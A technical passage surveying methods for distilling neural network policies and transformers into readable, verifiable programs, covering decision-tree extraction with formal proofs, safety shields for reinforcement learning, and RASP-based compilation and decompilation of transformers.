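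The tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues found that they could either improve the controller, by adding a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region, or make the game easier, by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either change, Z3 proved in about five seconds that the paddle never misses.

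The third study used cart-pole, the balancing task described above, where a tree with a single question earned the full reward. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays within a set angle for the first ten steps, from any start with all four state numbers within 0.05 of zero. The proof uses a linear approximation of the physics, which is accurate while the pole is nearly upright, but Bastani and colleagues did not bound its error.

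They also wanted to prove stability, which means that the system eventually settles at its goal. Neither the network nor the extracted tree was stable, because the reward had only required the pole to stay up. They therefore trained a new tree to copy a classical controller, computed from the equations of motion, instead of the network. This tree, which was learned but not extracted from a network, has a single question, with a linear formula in each leaf. To prove it stable, they found a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere nearby and always decreasing. The proof covers every start within 0.03 of the goal in all four numbers, and it again uses approximate physics, in this case a polynomial of degree five.

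None of these proofs applies to the original networks. In toy Pong, the network did not fail on the tree's counterexample, and Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it fails elsewhere. They didn't need to know, because the tree replaces the network, but the tree must then control the system without the network's help.

### Programs that drive

A program can remember earlier readings and calculate with them, which a small tree cannot easily do. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs that drive a simulated racing car. A person first supplies a sketch, a grammar that limits which programs the search may consider. Their sketch allowed programs that use conditions to switch between PID controllers, a type of controller that is standard in engineering. A PID controller adds three terms, based on the current distance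 from a target, the sum of recent distances and how fast the distance is changing.

The search looks for a program that imitates a trained network. It tries programs similar to the current one, tunes their numerical parameters and keeps the program whose outputs are closest to the network's on a set of recorded situations. This program then drives a lap, and the search labels the new situations with the network's actions and adds them to the set. The search stops when the reward no longer improves.

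This is one result, the program for the accelerator, in simplified notation:

```
target = 0.44 if abs(track_position) < 0.001 else 0.40
accel  = 3.97 * (target - rpm)
       + 0.01 * (sum of target - rpm over the last 5 readings)
       + 48.79 * (previous rpm - rpm)
```

It uses two of the 29 available sensors: the car's distance from the centre of the track, and its engine speed. The programs were slower than the network, especially on the harder track:

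| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program that imitates the network | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program found without the network | 2:07.09 | none in 12 hours |
| Imitation without new situations | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |

The last row shows the feedback problem in practice. Without labels for the situations that the programs themselves reached, the search never found a program that could finish a lap.

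The programs also steered more smoothly than the network and completed races on four unfamiliar tracks where the network crashed.

Verma and colleagues proved two kinds of property. The first is smoothness. If the recent engine-speed readings have changed by less than 0.006 in total, the accelerator output changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. One can confirm this by hand, since switching targets changes the output by at most 0.16 and the engine speed can add at most 0.32. The second is an upper and lower limit on the outputs, which they concede is not very useful here because the simulator already cuts off extreme values. Neither property guarantees that the car stays on the track. Proving that would require a model of how the car moves.

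### A verified program beside the network

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, included such a model and kept the network in use. They searched for a simple program that roughly imitated the network and was provably safe, then used it as a shield that overrode the network's action when necessary.

The proof depends on an inductive invariant. This is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system never leaves while the program is in control. Suppose x measures how far a machine has drifted from its proper position, and each step changes x to 1.2x + a. The action a must lie between −0.3 and 0.3, the machine starts with x between −0.5 and 0.5, and it fails if x goes above 2 or below −2. The program a = −0.3x turns x into 0.9x. If x is between −1 and 1, it stays there, so this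 range is an invariant.

Suppose x is 0.9 and the network proposes a = 0.2. The next x would be 1.28, outside the invariant, so the shield uses the program's action of −0.27 instead and x becomes 0.81. A shield that intervened only when the next step would cause a failure could act too late. At x = 1.6, even the strongest correction gives 1.62, and x keeps growing until the machine fails.

In real systems, Zhu and colleagues proceed as follows:

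1. Choose a form for the program, usually a weighted sum of the state's numbers.
2. Adjust the weights by random search so that the program's actions are close to the network's along simulated runs, with a large penalty for unsafe states.
3. Search for an invariant described by a polynomial that is at most zero on the starting states, positive on the unsafe ones and never increases while the program is in control.
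4. If none turns up, shrink the set of starting states and try again. Then write further programs for the starting states left over, until the invariants cover them all.
5. While the network is running, predict the next state from its proposed action. If that state lies inside the proven region, carry out the action. Otherwise, use the program's action.

For a pendulum that must stay within 23 degrees of upright, this produced three linear formulas, each with a condition for when to use it.

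Zhu and colleagues tested 15 simulated systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. The networks alone never failed on seven of these systems, and the shield never intervened there. On the other eight, the shield prevented every failure. Five of those eight are shown below, with the average number of steps the system took to settle:

| System | Failures, network alone | Interventions | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
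|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Platoon of eight cars | 40 | 1,080 | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

Even for the oscillator, the program took over on fewer than 2 per cent of steps. About a quarter of these interventions were unnecessary, because the network's action would have been safe. The shield added 21 per cent to the running time for the oscillator, and between 2 and 10 per cent elsewhere.

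The combined system is guaranteed never to reach an unsafe state from any of the starting states, however bad the network's proposals are. Fidelity does not affect this guarantee, only how often the program has to intervene. The guarantee does not cover how well the system does its job, which still depends mainly on the network.

The proof also holds only for the modelled system. The model advances in fixed time steps, and for the pendulum it replaces some of the physics with polynomials. The method can allow for disturbances if their maximum size is known. A faulty sensor or an unexpectedly strong gust of wind could still take the real machine outside the region proved safe.

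A shield also makes it easier to change the specification. When Zhu and colleagues tightened the pendulum's limit from 90 degrees to 30, the existing network failed in 41 of 1,000 runs. They wrote a new program and invariant instead of retraining the network. The new shield prevented all 41 failures and intervened on only 414 of five million steps.

### Performance kept and lost in later work

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 88 works on policies that people can read, 34 of which use surrogates for another policy. Many of these try to keep the surrogate small. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) converts trees into Python programs that experts can edit. The trees can compare two quantities directly, such as the positions of the ball and the paddle. With 64 nodes, the programs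 matched or beat the networks they were extracted from on six of eight Atari games, but they could not control two simulated walking robots, Walker2d and Hopper. Large trees can help with such tasks. Bastani and colleagues' tree for a running robot kept 96 per cent of the network's reward, but it had 9,757 nodes, and they report no proof about it.

The value of VIPER's weights is in dispute. With VIPER, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score at Pong, compared with 7,967 nodes with DAGGER. Kohler and colleagues found that trees of the same size scored about equally well on average with either method. They suggest that their result may differ because they used a different type of tree, because of how they limited its size, or because their networks' Q-values were poor estimates.

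Imitation can also waste a small tree's capacity. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, compared VIPER with a method that directly searches for the best tree with at most seven questions. On a task of crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and theirs scored 0.68, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the score of the best possible policy. VIPER had used some of its few leaves to copy the teacher's actions in a part of the lake that the tree itself never reached. But the direct method needs a complete list of states and the probability of every transition. On tic-tac-toe, with 2,424 states, it scored only 0.43 after two hours, compared with 0.80 for VIPER.

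If a tree will replace the network, searching for the tree directly makes the network unnecessary. But a network helped in one case. Zhu and colleagues could not directly train a linear control program to balance a pendulum with limited force, but quickly found one by imitating a network.

When several controllers share an environment, the right action for one may depend on what the others do. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore grows all the trees together, using predictions of each other's actions. A safety proof would also have to cover the trees jointly or state its assumptions about the other controllers.

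In *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to read a controller's inputs and actions and write a formula that imitates it. The controllers are networks with 300 weights that move simulated animals around a grid in search of grass. One possible formula amounts to "go to the neighbouring square with the most grass". Nobody had formulas for the networks, so Wang and colleagues trained the transformer on random formulas, with random inputs and the resulting actions. On average, its formulas matched the networks' actions more often than those from a genetic algorithm, and it found them much faster. They mention verification only as a possible use of such compact formulas.

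General-purpose language models can write control programs without a network to imitate. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) reports that earlier systems of this kind took numerical constants directly from the language model, which often led to poor controllers. It adds a separate numerical search for the constants, as Verma and colleagues had already done in their program search.

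Zheng, Ren and He (2026), in *Program Distillation*, had ten language models write and revise programs for 27 control tasks, using feedback on how well the programs performed. The best programs, by Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1. Networks trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, averaged 0.656, and five of the ten language models beat that score. Each network had only one training run per task, of at most a million steps, so longer training might narrow the gap. Despite the word "distillation", the programs do not imitate another controller's actions, so there is no fidelity to measure. They are selected by their average score in simulated runs, which does not prove them safe, since the toy Pong tree also had a perfect score before Z3 found a ball it could miss.

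## Transformers compiled from programs or trained to be read as programs

MIPS and VIPER were applied to networks whose inner workings were unknown, so researchers could compare an extracted program's answers with the network's but had no correct program to compare it with. For transformers, researchers can avoid this problem by writing the program first and computing weights that carry it out, or by training a transformer under restrictions that make it easy to translate into code. Both approaches rely on a programming language whose operations match a transformer's.

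### RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed such a language, RASP. A RASP program starts with two sequences, `tokens` (the input symbols) and `indices` (their positions, counted from 0), and builds new sequences of the same length with three operations:

- An **elementwise** operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there. For example, `indices + 1` gives 1, 2, 3 and so on. This corresponds to an MLP layer.
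- **Select** compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as holding the same token. The resulting table corresponds to a head's attention pattern.
- **Aggregate** gives each position the average of the values at the positions it selected. This corresponds to the mixing step of an attention head.

RASP leaves out operations that a transformer cannot perform. For example, it has no loops that run longer on longer inputs, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

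Two lines count how often each token occurs:

```
same  = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count = selector_width(same)
```

For the string "hello", the first line produces this table, in which each row shows what one position selects:

| | h | e | l | l | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **h** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **e** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **l** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **l** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
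| **o** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second line counts the 1s in each row, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. An attention head can't do this directly, because it averages, and the average of any number of 1s is 1. To get around this, a start marker is put in front of the string, and every position selects the marker as well. The head then averages a sequence that is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. A position that selects w letters receives x = 1/(1 + w), and an MLP layer recovers w as 1/x − 1. For "h", x is 1/2 and the count is 1, while for each "l", x is 1/3 and the count is 2.

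A RASP program also shows how large a transformer the task should need. To reverse a string, each position must fetch the token at the mirrored position, which requires knowing the string's length. One head computes the length, and a head in the next layer moves the tokens. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted size on eight tasks, and the best transformer scored above 99.5 per cent on seven of them. When they removed a layer, average accuracy on reversal fell from 99.9 to 23.1 per cent.

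The RASP program for sorting needs two layers, but transformers with one layer still averaged 99.0 per cent accuracy. They appear to have counted how often each symbol of the small alphabet occurred, which is enough to write out the sorted string. In the reversal network, the second head did what the program specifies, but the first seemed to find the length in another way. A trained network can therefore solve a task differently from the program a person would write, even when it has exactly the size that program predicts.

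### From a program to weights

Weiss and colleagues worked out the number of layers and heads but not the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that produces the weights as well. Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are x's:

```
is_x   = (tokens == "x")
so_far = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac   = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
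```

Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph, in which `tokens` leads to `is_x`, and `is_x` and `indices` lead to `frac`.
2. List the values that each variable can take. There are finitely many, because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length in advance.
3. Turn each operation into a network component. An elementwise operation becomes a small MLP, which acts as a lookup table if its inputs and outputs are symbols. A select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head, with one matrix for where to look and another for what to copy.
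4. Assign the components to layers so that each comes after those it depends on. Tracr uses rules of thumb here and sometimes produces more layers than necessary.
5. Give every variable its own coordinates in the residual stream, which no other variable uses in any layer. A numerical variable takes one coordinate. A categorical variable, which takes values from a fixed list, has one coordinate per value, with a 1 for the current value and 0s for the others (a one-hot code).
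6. Merge the components in each layer and write out the weight matrices.

The compiled network's residual stream has 14 coordinates. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac`. On the string "xacx", they fill up as follows:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x`, after the first MLP layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac`, after the second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

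The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing. They are there only because the two types of layer have to alternate.

The compiled network follows the program very closely but not exactly. An attention head can't give a token a weight of exactly zero, so Tracr multiplies all attention scores by 100, which gives an unselected token about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ times the weight of a selected one. The MLPs approximate numerical functions accurately at the values listed in step 2. A proof about the RASP program would therefore apply to the compiled network if someone also proved the compiler correct and bounded these errors.

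Some RASP programs need rewriting before Tracr can compile them. RASP allows a position to select every token that meets condition A or condition B, but a single head cannot do this in general. Adding the scores for the two conditions gives 2 to tokens that meet both and 1 to tokens that meet only one. Once these scores are multiplied by 100, the head ignores the second group. The programmer can instead combine the variables into pairs and write a single condition on the pairs, but two variables with ten values each then need 100 coordinates instead of 20.

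Later compilers handle a wider range of programs. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) adds loops and can compile programs to Universal Transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) uses a language, PSL, that is modelled on the if-then rules used in cognitive science and designed for transformers that process their input from left to right.

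### Tests with a known answer

A compiled network can be used to test methods for discovering how a network works. If a method applied to the network above doesn't find a component that recognises x's and a later head that averages the results, its account is wrong, even if it predicts every output. Lindner and colleagues report that Conmy and others used Tracr this way to evaluate an automatic search for the parts of a transformer responsible for a behaviour. They suggest building libraries of such test cases, so that researchers can score methods instead of judging them by a few examples.

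A compiler can also supply training data for a decompiler, since it can turn any number of programs into pairs of program and weights. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) uses neural networks to recover the programs from the weights. Requiring an exact copy of the source code is too strict a test of a decompiler for most purposes, because two programs can differ in every line and still compute the same function. But a study of mechanisms needs more than matching outputs, because the decompiler could return a sorting program that works differently from the one in the weights.

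The main objection to these tests is that compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones. In a Tracr network, each variable has its own coordinates, so one can almost read the program off the activations. Trained networks often store more features than they have coordinates by using overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. A method may therefore succeed on compiled networks only because they are tidy. Lindner and colleagues accept this and call such tests a minimum bar, not a full validation. A method may also fail on compiled networks but work on trained ones, because it depends on features that only trained networks have.

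They also tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer coordinates. They froze the compiled weights and trained only the matrix that translates between the old and new coordinates. The fraction-counting network worked as well with 6 coordinates as with 14. With 8 coordinates, the learned matrix dropped the tokens a, b and c, which the task doesn't need, and mostly kept separate directions for `is_x` and `frac`. It stored the positions in overlapping directions, as in superposition.

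A compressed sorting network reached almost perfect accuracy, but the average similarity between its layers' outputs and those of the compiled network stayed around 0.8, where 1 means identical direction. The compiled network stored each token's target position as a one-hot code, while the compressed one appeared to use a single number. The original RASP program therefore no longer exactly described the network's steps, even though training had explicitly rewarded matching the layers' outputs.

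### Transformer Programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, train transformers on examples but restrict them so that a fixed procedure can translate the result into Python. They impose three main restrictions:

- Every variable is categorical, with k possible values, and has its own coordinates, as in Tracr. (A special type of head can also count, and its results are whole numbers within a known range.)
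- An attention head reads one variable as the query, one as the key and one as the value to copy. It has a table that pairs each query value with exactly one key value, and it copies from a single position, the nearest match. If nothing matches, it copies from the first position. Researchers call this hard attention.
- An MLP reads two variables and outputs one. With k = 8, there are only 64 combinations of two categorical inputs, so the procedure can list them all in a lookup table.

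These restrictions make training harder, because ordinary training changes weights in small steps, while the choice of which variable a head reads is all-or-nothing. Friedman and colleagues give each option a score and turn the scores into proportions, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67, 24 and 9 per cent. During training, they first divide the scores by a "temperature" that gradually falls, which increases the top option's share. In this example, it exceeds 99.99 per cent at a temperature of 0.1. They also add random noise to the scores so that the network tries different options early on. After training, they keep the highest-scoring option for each choice.

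A small example is a network with two heads that reads alternating letters and numbers, ending with a letter, and has to return the number that followed the same letter earlier. For "a1b2b2a" the answer is 1. The first head copies the previous token to each position:

| Token | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token before it | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

The second head uses the last token, "a", to find a position whose previous token was "a", and copies the 1 there. The network learned this from examples and made no mistakes on the test set.

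Friedman and colleagues then used tasks from the RASP paper, with at most 8 tokens (16 for the bracket tasks). Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, repeated the experiments and compared the results with those of their own improved version. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the length of the Python program in brackets:

| Task | Friedman and colleagues | Repeated by Lai-Dang and colleagues | Improved version |
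|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.79 | 99.74 (859 lines) | 99.99 (779 lines) |
| Count each token | 100.0 | 99.94 (199) | 99.95 (189) |
| Count tokens that are equally frequent | 98.40 | 66.78 (586) | 91.81 (513) |
| Sort | 99.83 | 99.98 (945) | 99.86 (895) |
| Order by frequency | 75.69 | 76.44 (1,334) | 80.80 (894) |
| Brackets, one kind | 99.30 | 99.69 (1,297) | 99.93 (1,086) |
| Brackets, two kinds | 99.09 | 97.98 (1,316) | 98.14 (1,065) |

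To make its choices, the network in the improved version shifts during training to a function called sparsemax, which can set proportions to exactly zero. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, sparsemax gives 100, 0 and 0 per cent even at a temperature of 1. The improved version also blends the matching tables with numerical attention scores and adds position information to the counting heads. The programs are all shorter, but the largest gain in accuracy, on the third task, is doubtful. The new accuracy of 91.81 per cent is far above that of the repeated experiment but below the 98.40 per cent that Friedman and colleagues originally reported.

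Programs extracted from trained transformers are much longer than those people write. Tracr's program for sorting distinct numbers takes four lines. Friedman and colleagues examined a sorting program of about 300 lines, from a smaller network than their best one, and found a collection of heuristics. One attention head, for example, checks for a 1 when filling the first or second place and for a 4 when filling the next four places. If the digit is present, it becomes a more likely output there.

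Friedman and colleagues nevertheless call the program functionally identical to the network, because the procedure only rewrites what the network already does. Most extracted models lack this property. If the translation is correct, a proof about the program is also a proof about the network. That proof must cover the final step too, which adds up numerical weights for each possible output and which the 300 lines leave out. For sorting, no clever proof is necessary, because a computer could check the program on every input. With at most eight tokens from a vocabulary of eight, there are fewer than 20 million inputs.

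The method also worked on one practical task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences of up to 32 words. The program scored 76.1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed names and false alarms, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer of comparable size and 66.2 for giving each word its most common label. The program describes every word with four categorical variables of 32 values each. One value covers words such as "at" and "In", and a word that follows one of these is more likely to be labelled a place. A reader can follow each of these clues, but the label depends on a weighted sum of many clues.

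### The Discrete Transformer

Categorical variables are awkward for arithmetic. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Discrete Transformer, whose variables are single numbers, including fractions. Each head picks one position and copies one number from it. Each small MLP takes two numbers and outputs one, and the network's answer is a weighted sum of all the variables. As in Transformer Programs, the temperature falls during training (here from 10 to 0.1) until each choice of variable or position is practically fixed.

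Extraction then proceeds in four steps:

1. Test each head for two patterns on validation data: whether it looks back a fixed number of positions, and whether it picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. A head passes if it follows the pattern in a large enough share of cases.
2. Record the inputs and outputs of each small MLP and use symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fits them.
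3. Start from the final sum and drop the variables whose weights are close to zero.
4. Replace each remaining variable with its formula or copying rule until only the inputs are left.

In one task, the network had to compute the parity of the last two bits. Writing x for the current bit and y for the previous one, the extracted code amounts to

```
v      = 3.57*(x - 0.41)*(y - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56*v + 0.17*x + 0.17*y
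```

Two heads both copy the previous bit, and the second line adds their weights together. Multiplying out gives

output ≈ 0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.01,

which is x + y − 2xy apart from small errors in the coefficients. This formula gives 0 when both bits are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are 1. The unsimplified code stays within 0.02 of these values, so rounding its output to the nearest whole number gives the right answer in all four cases. Checking four cases is a complete proof for the code.

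Zhang and colleagues tested 24 tasks with whole-number answers, mostly taken from the MIPS benchmark. They left out tasks whose rules the formula search could not express, such as recognising palindromes. The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of the 24, while MIPS had solved 21. These are the four exceptions:

| Task | Program's accuracy | Program's error | Network's error in training |
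|---|---|---|---|
| Binary division by 3 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Motion in a magnetic field | 0.02 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Balanced parentheses | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Binary addition | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Both errors are root mean squared errors, and the last column is the square root of the training loss that Zhang and colleagues report. The two columns are nearly equal, which suggests that the networks had not learned these tasks and that the programs reproduced their failures. It also suggests that the program's error measures its distance from the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues present low errors as evidence of high fidelity, but on tasks like these, an error measured this way would not show how closely the program follows the network.

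The method also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a moving average and a damped oscillator, which MIPS cannot represent. The programs' errors on these tasks were all below 0.01.

Different restrictions lead to different programs for the same task. To find the larger of the last two numbers, the network normally computes y + ReLU(x − y). When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, it learned a head that picks the larger number and copies it. In a simulation of a spring, each position depends on the two before it. When they hid those two positions, the network learned an equivalent rule that uses the position three steps back. These programs show how a network solved the task under particular restrictions, and an ordinary transformer may solve it differently.

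Unlike a Transformer Program, the extracted code only approximates the network. A head can pass the pattern test and still occasionally break the pattern, and the formulas are fitted to recorded values. Zhang and colleagues accept the approximation to keep the formulas short.

### What the restrictions cost

Hard attention reduces what a transformer can compute. Weiss and colleagues cite Hahn's proof that transformers with hard attention cannot recognise correctly nested brackets of two kinds. Friedman and colleagues report 99.09 per cent accuracy on a version of this task, but only for inputs of at most 16 tokens. Their matching tables are a further limit, because a head that pairs each value with exactly one other cannot easily select "all smaller numbers", which the usual RASP program for sorting requires. When they tried tables that allow several matches, accuracy was similar but the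 programs were harder to understand.

Both standard transformers and Transformer Programs lose accuracy on longer inputs and larger vocabularies, but Transformer Programs lose much more. In the hardest setting, the gap exceeded 50 percentage points. Friedman and colleagues attribute this mainly to training. For many tasks, they could write a perfect program that met the restrictions, but training failed to find it.

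The Discrete Transformer has a more basic limit, because each head fetches only one number. With one layer and two heads, the output is a formula in at most three numbers, the current one and two from other positions. Combining information from many positions can therefore take more layers as the input grows. The two-input MLPs are also restrictive. In one small network, they failed on the parity of the last three bits, which three-input MLPs solved almost perfectly.

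The network can do tasks that need a memory only because it has access to its own earlier answers. For a running sum, the program adds the next input, which it finds exactly nine places back, to the previous total. This distance is correct only for sequences of ten numbers, the length used in all the experiments, so the program would fetch the wrong number for a sequence of eleven. Division by 3 requires carrying a remainder from digit to digit. The network may have failed at this because its earlier answers give the remainder only indirectly.

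## Recovering programs from ordinary trained transformers

The restrictions of a Transformer Program or a Discrete Transformer must be in place during training, so they don't help with a transformer already trained in the usual way. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite such a transformer as a very long program, then delete and simplify lines until a person can read the rest.

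### The language D-RASP

Their networks follow the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. At each position, the residual stream starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token and one for the position.

The target language, D-RASP ("decompiled RASP"), keeps RASP's three operations, but its selectors give every pair of positions a score instead of just marking some pairs. The aggregate operation turns these scores into proportions with softmax, the formula transformers use. A fourth operation, `project`, converts a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

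Every program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold one-hot codes for the token and the position. Averaging one-hot codes gives the share of each value. For the string "aab", the average of `token` is 2/3 for "a" and 1/3 for "b". A reader therefore knows what each number in the variable stands for, which is rarely true in the residual stream.

### Rewriting the network line by line

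Let E be the matrix that holds the token vectors and P the matrix that holds the position vectors. The residual stream then starts as E·token + P·pos. An attention head takes a weighted average of this over the positions it attends to and multiplies the result by a matrix V. Both steps are linear, so the sum can be split:

head's output = V·E·(average of token) + V·P·(average of pos).

The two averages become new variables in the program. A head in a later layer can average them again to produce more variables. Each variable corresponds to one path, from the tokens or the positions through a particular series of heads. The variable has one number per token or one per position however long the path is, because averaging doesn't change what the numbers stand for. The matrices along the path multiply into a single matrix, which the program applies where it uses the variable.

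Attention scores split in a similar way. Each score is the product of a query vector, computed at the attending position, and a key vector, computed at the position it attends to. In the first layer, each vector is the sum of a token part and a position part, so the product has four terms and the program needs four selectors per head. The token-token selector is a table with one entry for every pair of tokens. Its size depends only on the vocabulary, so it is the same for a residual stream of 16 numbers as for one of 256.

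An MLP is not linear, so the program represents it as one elementwise operation on all the variables computed so far. Its output starts new paths, and the numbers in that output have no predefined meaning.

Layer normalisation, which GPT-2 applies before each attention and MLP layer, prevents this splitting. It subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. The vectors (2, −2) and (4, −4) both normalise to (1, −1), and these results add up to (2, −2). But if we add the vectors first, we get (6, −6), which normalises to (1, −1). Huang and colleagues therefore replace each standard deviation with a constant, which makes the operation linear. They train the constants to change the network's predictions as little as possible. They cite Baroni and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning can adapt trained language models to linear normalisation with little loss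 in performance.

By the equivalence theorem, every GPT-2-style transformer that meets this condition has a D-RASP program that computes the same function, and one can calculate the program directly from the weights. The proof goes layer by layer. If the residual stream entering a layer is a sum of matrices times variables, the construction above shows that the stream leaving it is too. The program exactly matches the network with the constants in place, but how closely it matches the network as trained depends on how accurate the constants are.

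The program grows very quickly with depth. With four heads per layer, each variable produces four new ones, so the number of variables grows at least fivefold at every layer. The number of selectors grows even faster because each head needs one for every pair of variables. Huang and colleagues count 56 lines for a network with one layer and four heads, and 16,201,616 lines for one with four layers of four heads. These counts assume that each MLP has been split into functions of one variable, a simplification from the second step that doubles the number of variables again. The last of the four layers then starts with 2,000 variables, and its four heads need 4 × 2,000² = 16 million selectors. Without this split, the same formula gives 331,700 lines.

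### Cutting the program down

The second step looks for a short program that behaves like the long one:

1. **Pruning.** Put a gate on every connection in the network. A closed gate replaces the signal with a fixed vector, so the connection no longer carries information about the input (an ablation). Train all the gates together, with one penalty for each open gate and another for departing from the original network's predictions.
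2. **Splitting.** Where possible, replace each MLP with a sum of smaller functions that take one variable each, and fit them to the original behaviour.
3. **Naming.** Try to replace each remaining matrix or MLP with a primitive, a standard operation from a fixed library. One primitive selects positions that hold the same token, another selects the previous position, and a third keeps only the largest number in a list.
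4. **Tidying.** Push the entries of matrices that match no primitive towards zero and whole numbers. For an MLP that matches none, show a person sample inputs and outputs.

Pruning starts with connections between whole heads and MLPs, then expands only the connections that remain into paths, and finally prunes individual selectors, so it never requires writing out all 16 million lines.

In the published programs, the library's primitives replaced only 34 per cent of the select operations, 30 per cent of the projections and 19 per cent of the MLPs. A line such as `new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)` can therefore contain a small neural network, which a proof tool would have to analyse as a neural network.

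Huang and colleagues accept a program if its match accuracy is at least 90 per cent, and they keep the shortest pruned program that passes. Match accuracy is a strict form of fidelity: the share of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that training scored. If errors were independent, 90 per cent match accuracy on 75-token answers would mean agreement on about 99.86 per cent of individual tokens.

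The theorem guarantees equality on every input, but that guarantee no longer holds after this second step, because pruning and replacement preserve the network's behaviour only approximately. The result is tested only on random samples. The program may disagree with the network on one input in ten, and the method does not identify which inputs those are.

### The most frequent character

One task was to read a string of letters and return the most common one. From the network with 16,201,616 lines, the method extracted a program of three lines, which amounts to

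```
a1         = average of all tokens so far
scores     = 10,000 * a1, ignoring the special tokens
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues use the string "obro". The network reads it between a start marker (BOS) and a separator (SEP), and has to answer at the separator. At that point the program has seen six tokens:

| | BOS | o | b | r | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
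| `a1` | 1/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| `scores` | 0 | 3,333 | 1,667 | 1,667 | 0 |

Softmax gives almost all the weight to the highest score, so the answer is "o". Even in a string of 150 letters, a lead of one occurrence separates the scores by more than 60, which is enough to decide the answer.

In exact arithmetic, this program is easy to prove correct for strings of any length that have one most frequent letter. Each share is a count divided by the same total, so the most frequent letter has the largest share. The original network gets 0.3 per cent of the longest test strings wrong. The one-layer network, which yielded essentially the same program, gets 1.6 per cent of them wrong. As with Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N rules, simplifying the network removed some of its mistakes.

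### Copying a string without repeats

In another task, the network had to copy a sequence of numbers, none of which occurs twice, and then output an end marker (EOS). The extracted program uses two select-aggregate pairs:

```
before = the token one position back
next   = the token at the position whose "before" equals the current token
answer = next, or EOS if that is not a number
```

For the sequence 7, 3, 9, the variables develop like this:

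| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | BOS | 7 | 3 | 9 | SEP | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| `before` | – | BOS | 7 | 3 | 9 | SEP | 7 | 3 |
| `answer` | | | | | 7 | 3 | 9 | EOS |

At the separator, the program uses special handling to fetch the first number. At position 6, where the current token is 7, it looks for a position whose `before` is 7, finds position 3 and outputs the token there, which is 3. At position 8, the match is the separator, so a constant that favours EOS determines the output.

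Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models. The letters-and-numbers Transformer Program in the previous section works the same way, but here the mechanism came from a network trained without restrictions.

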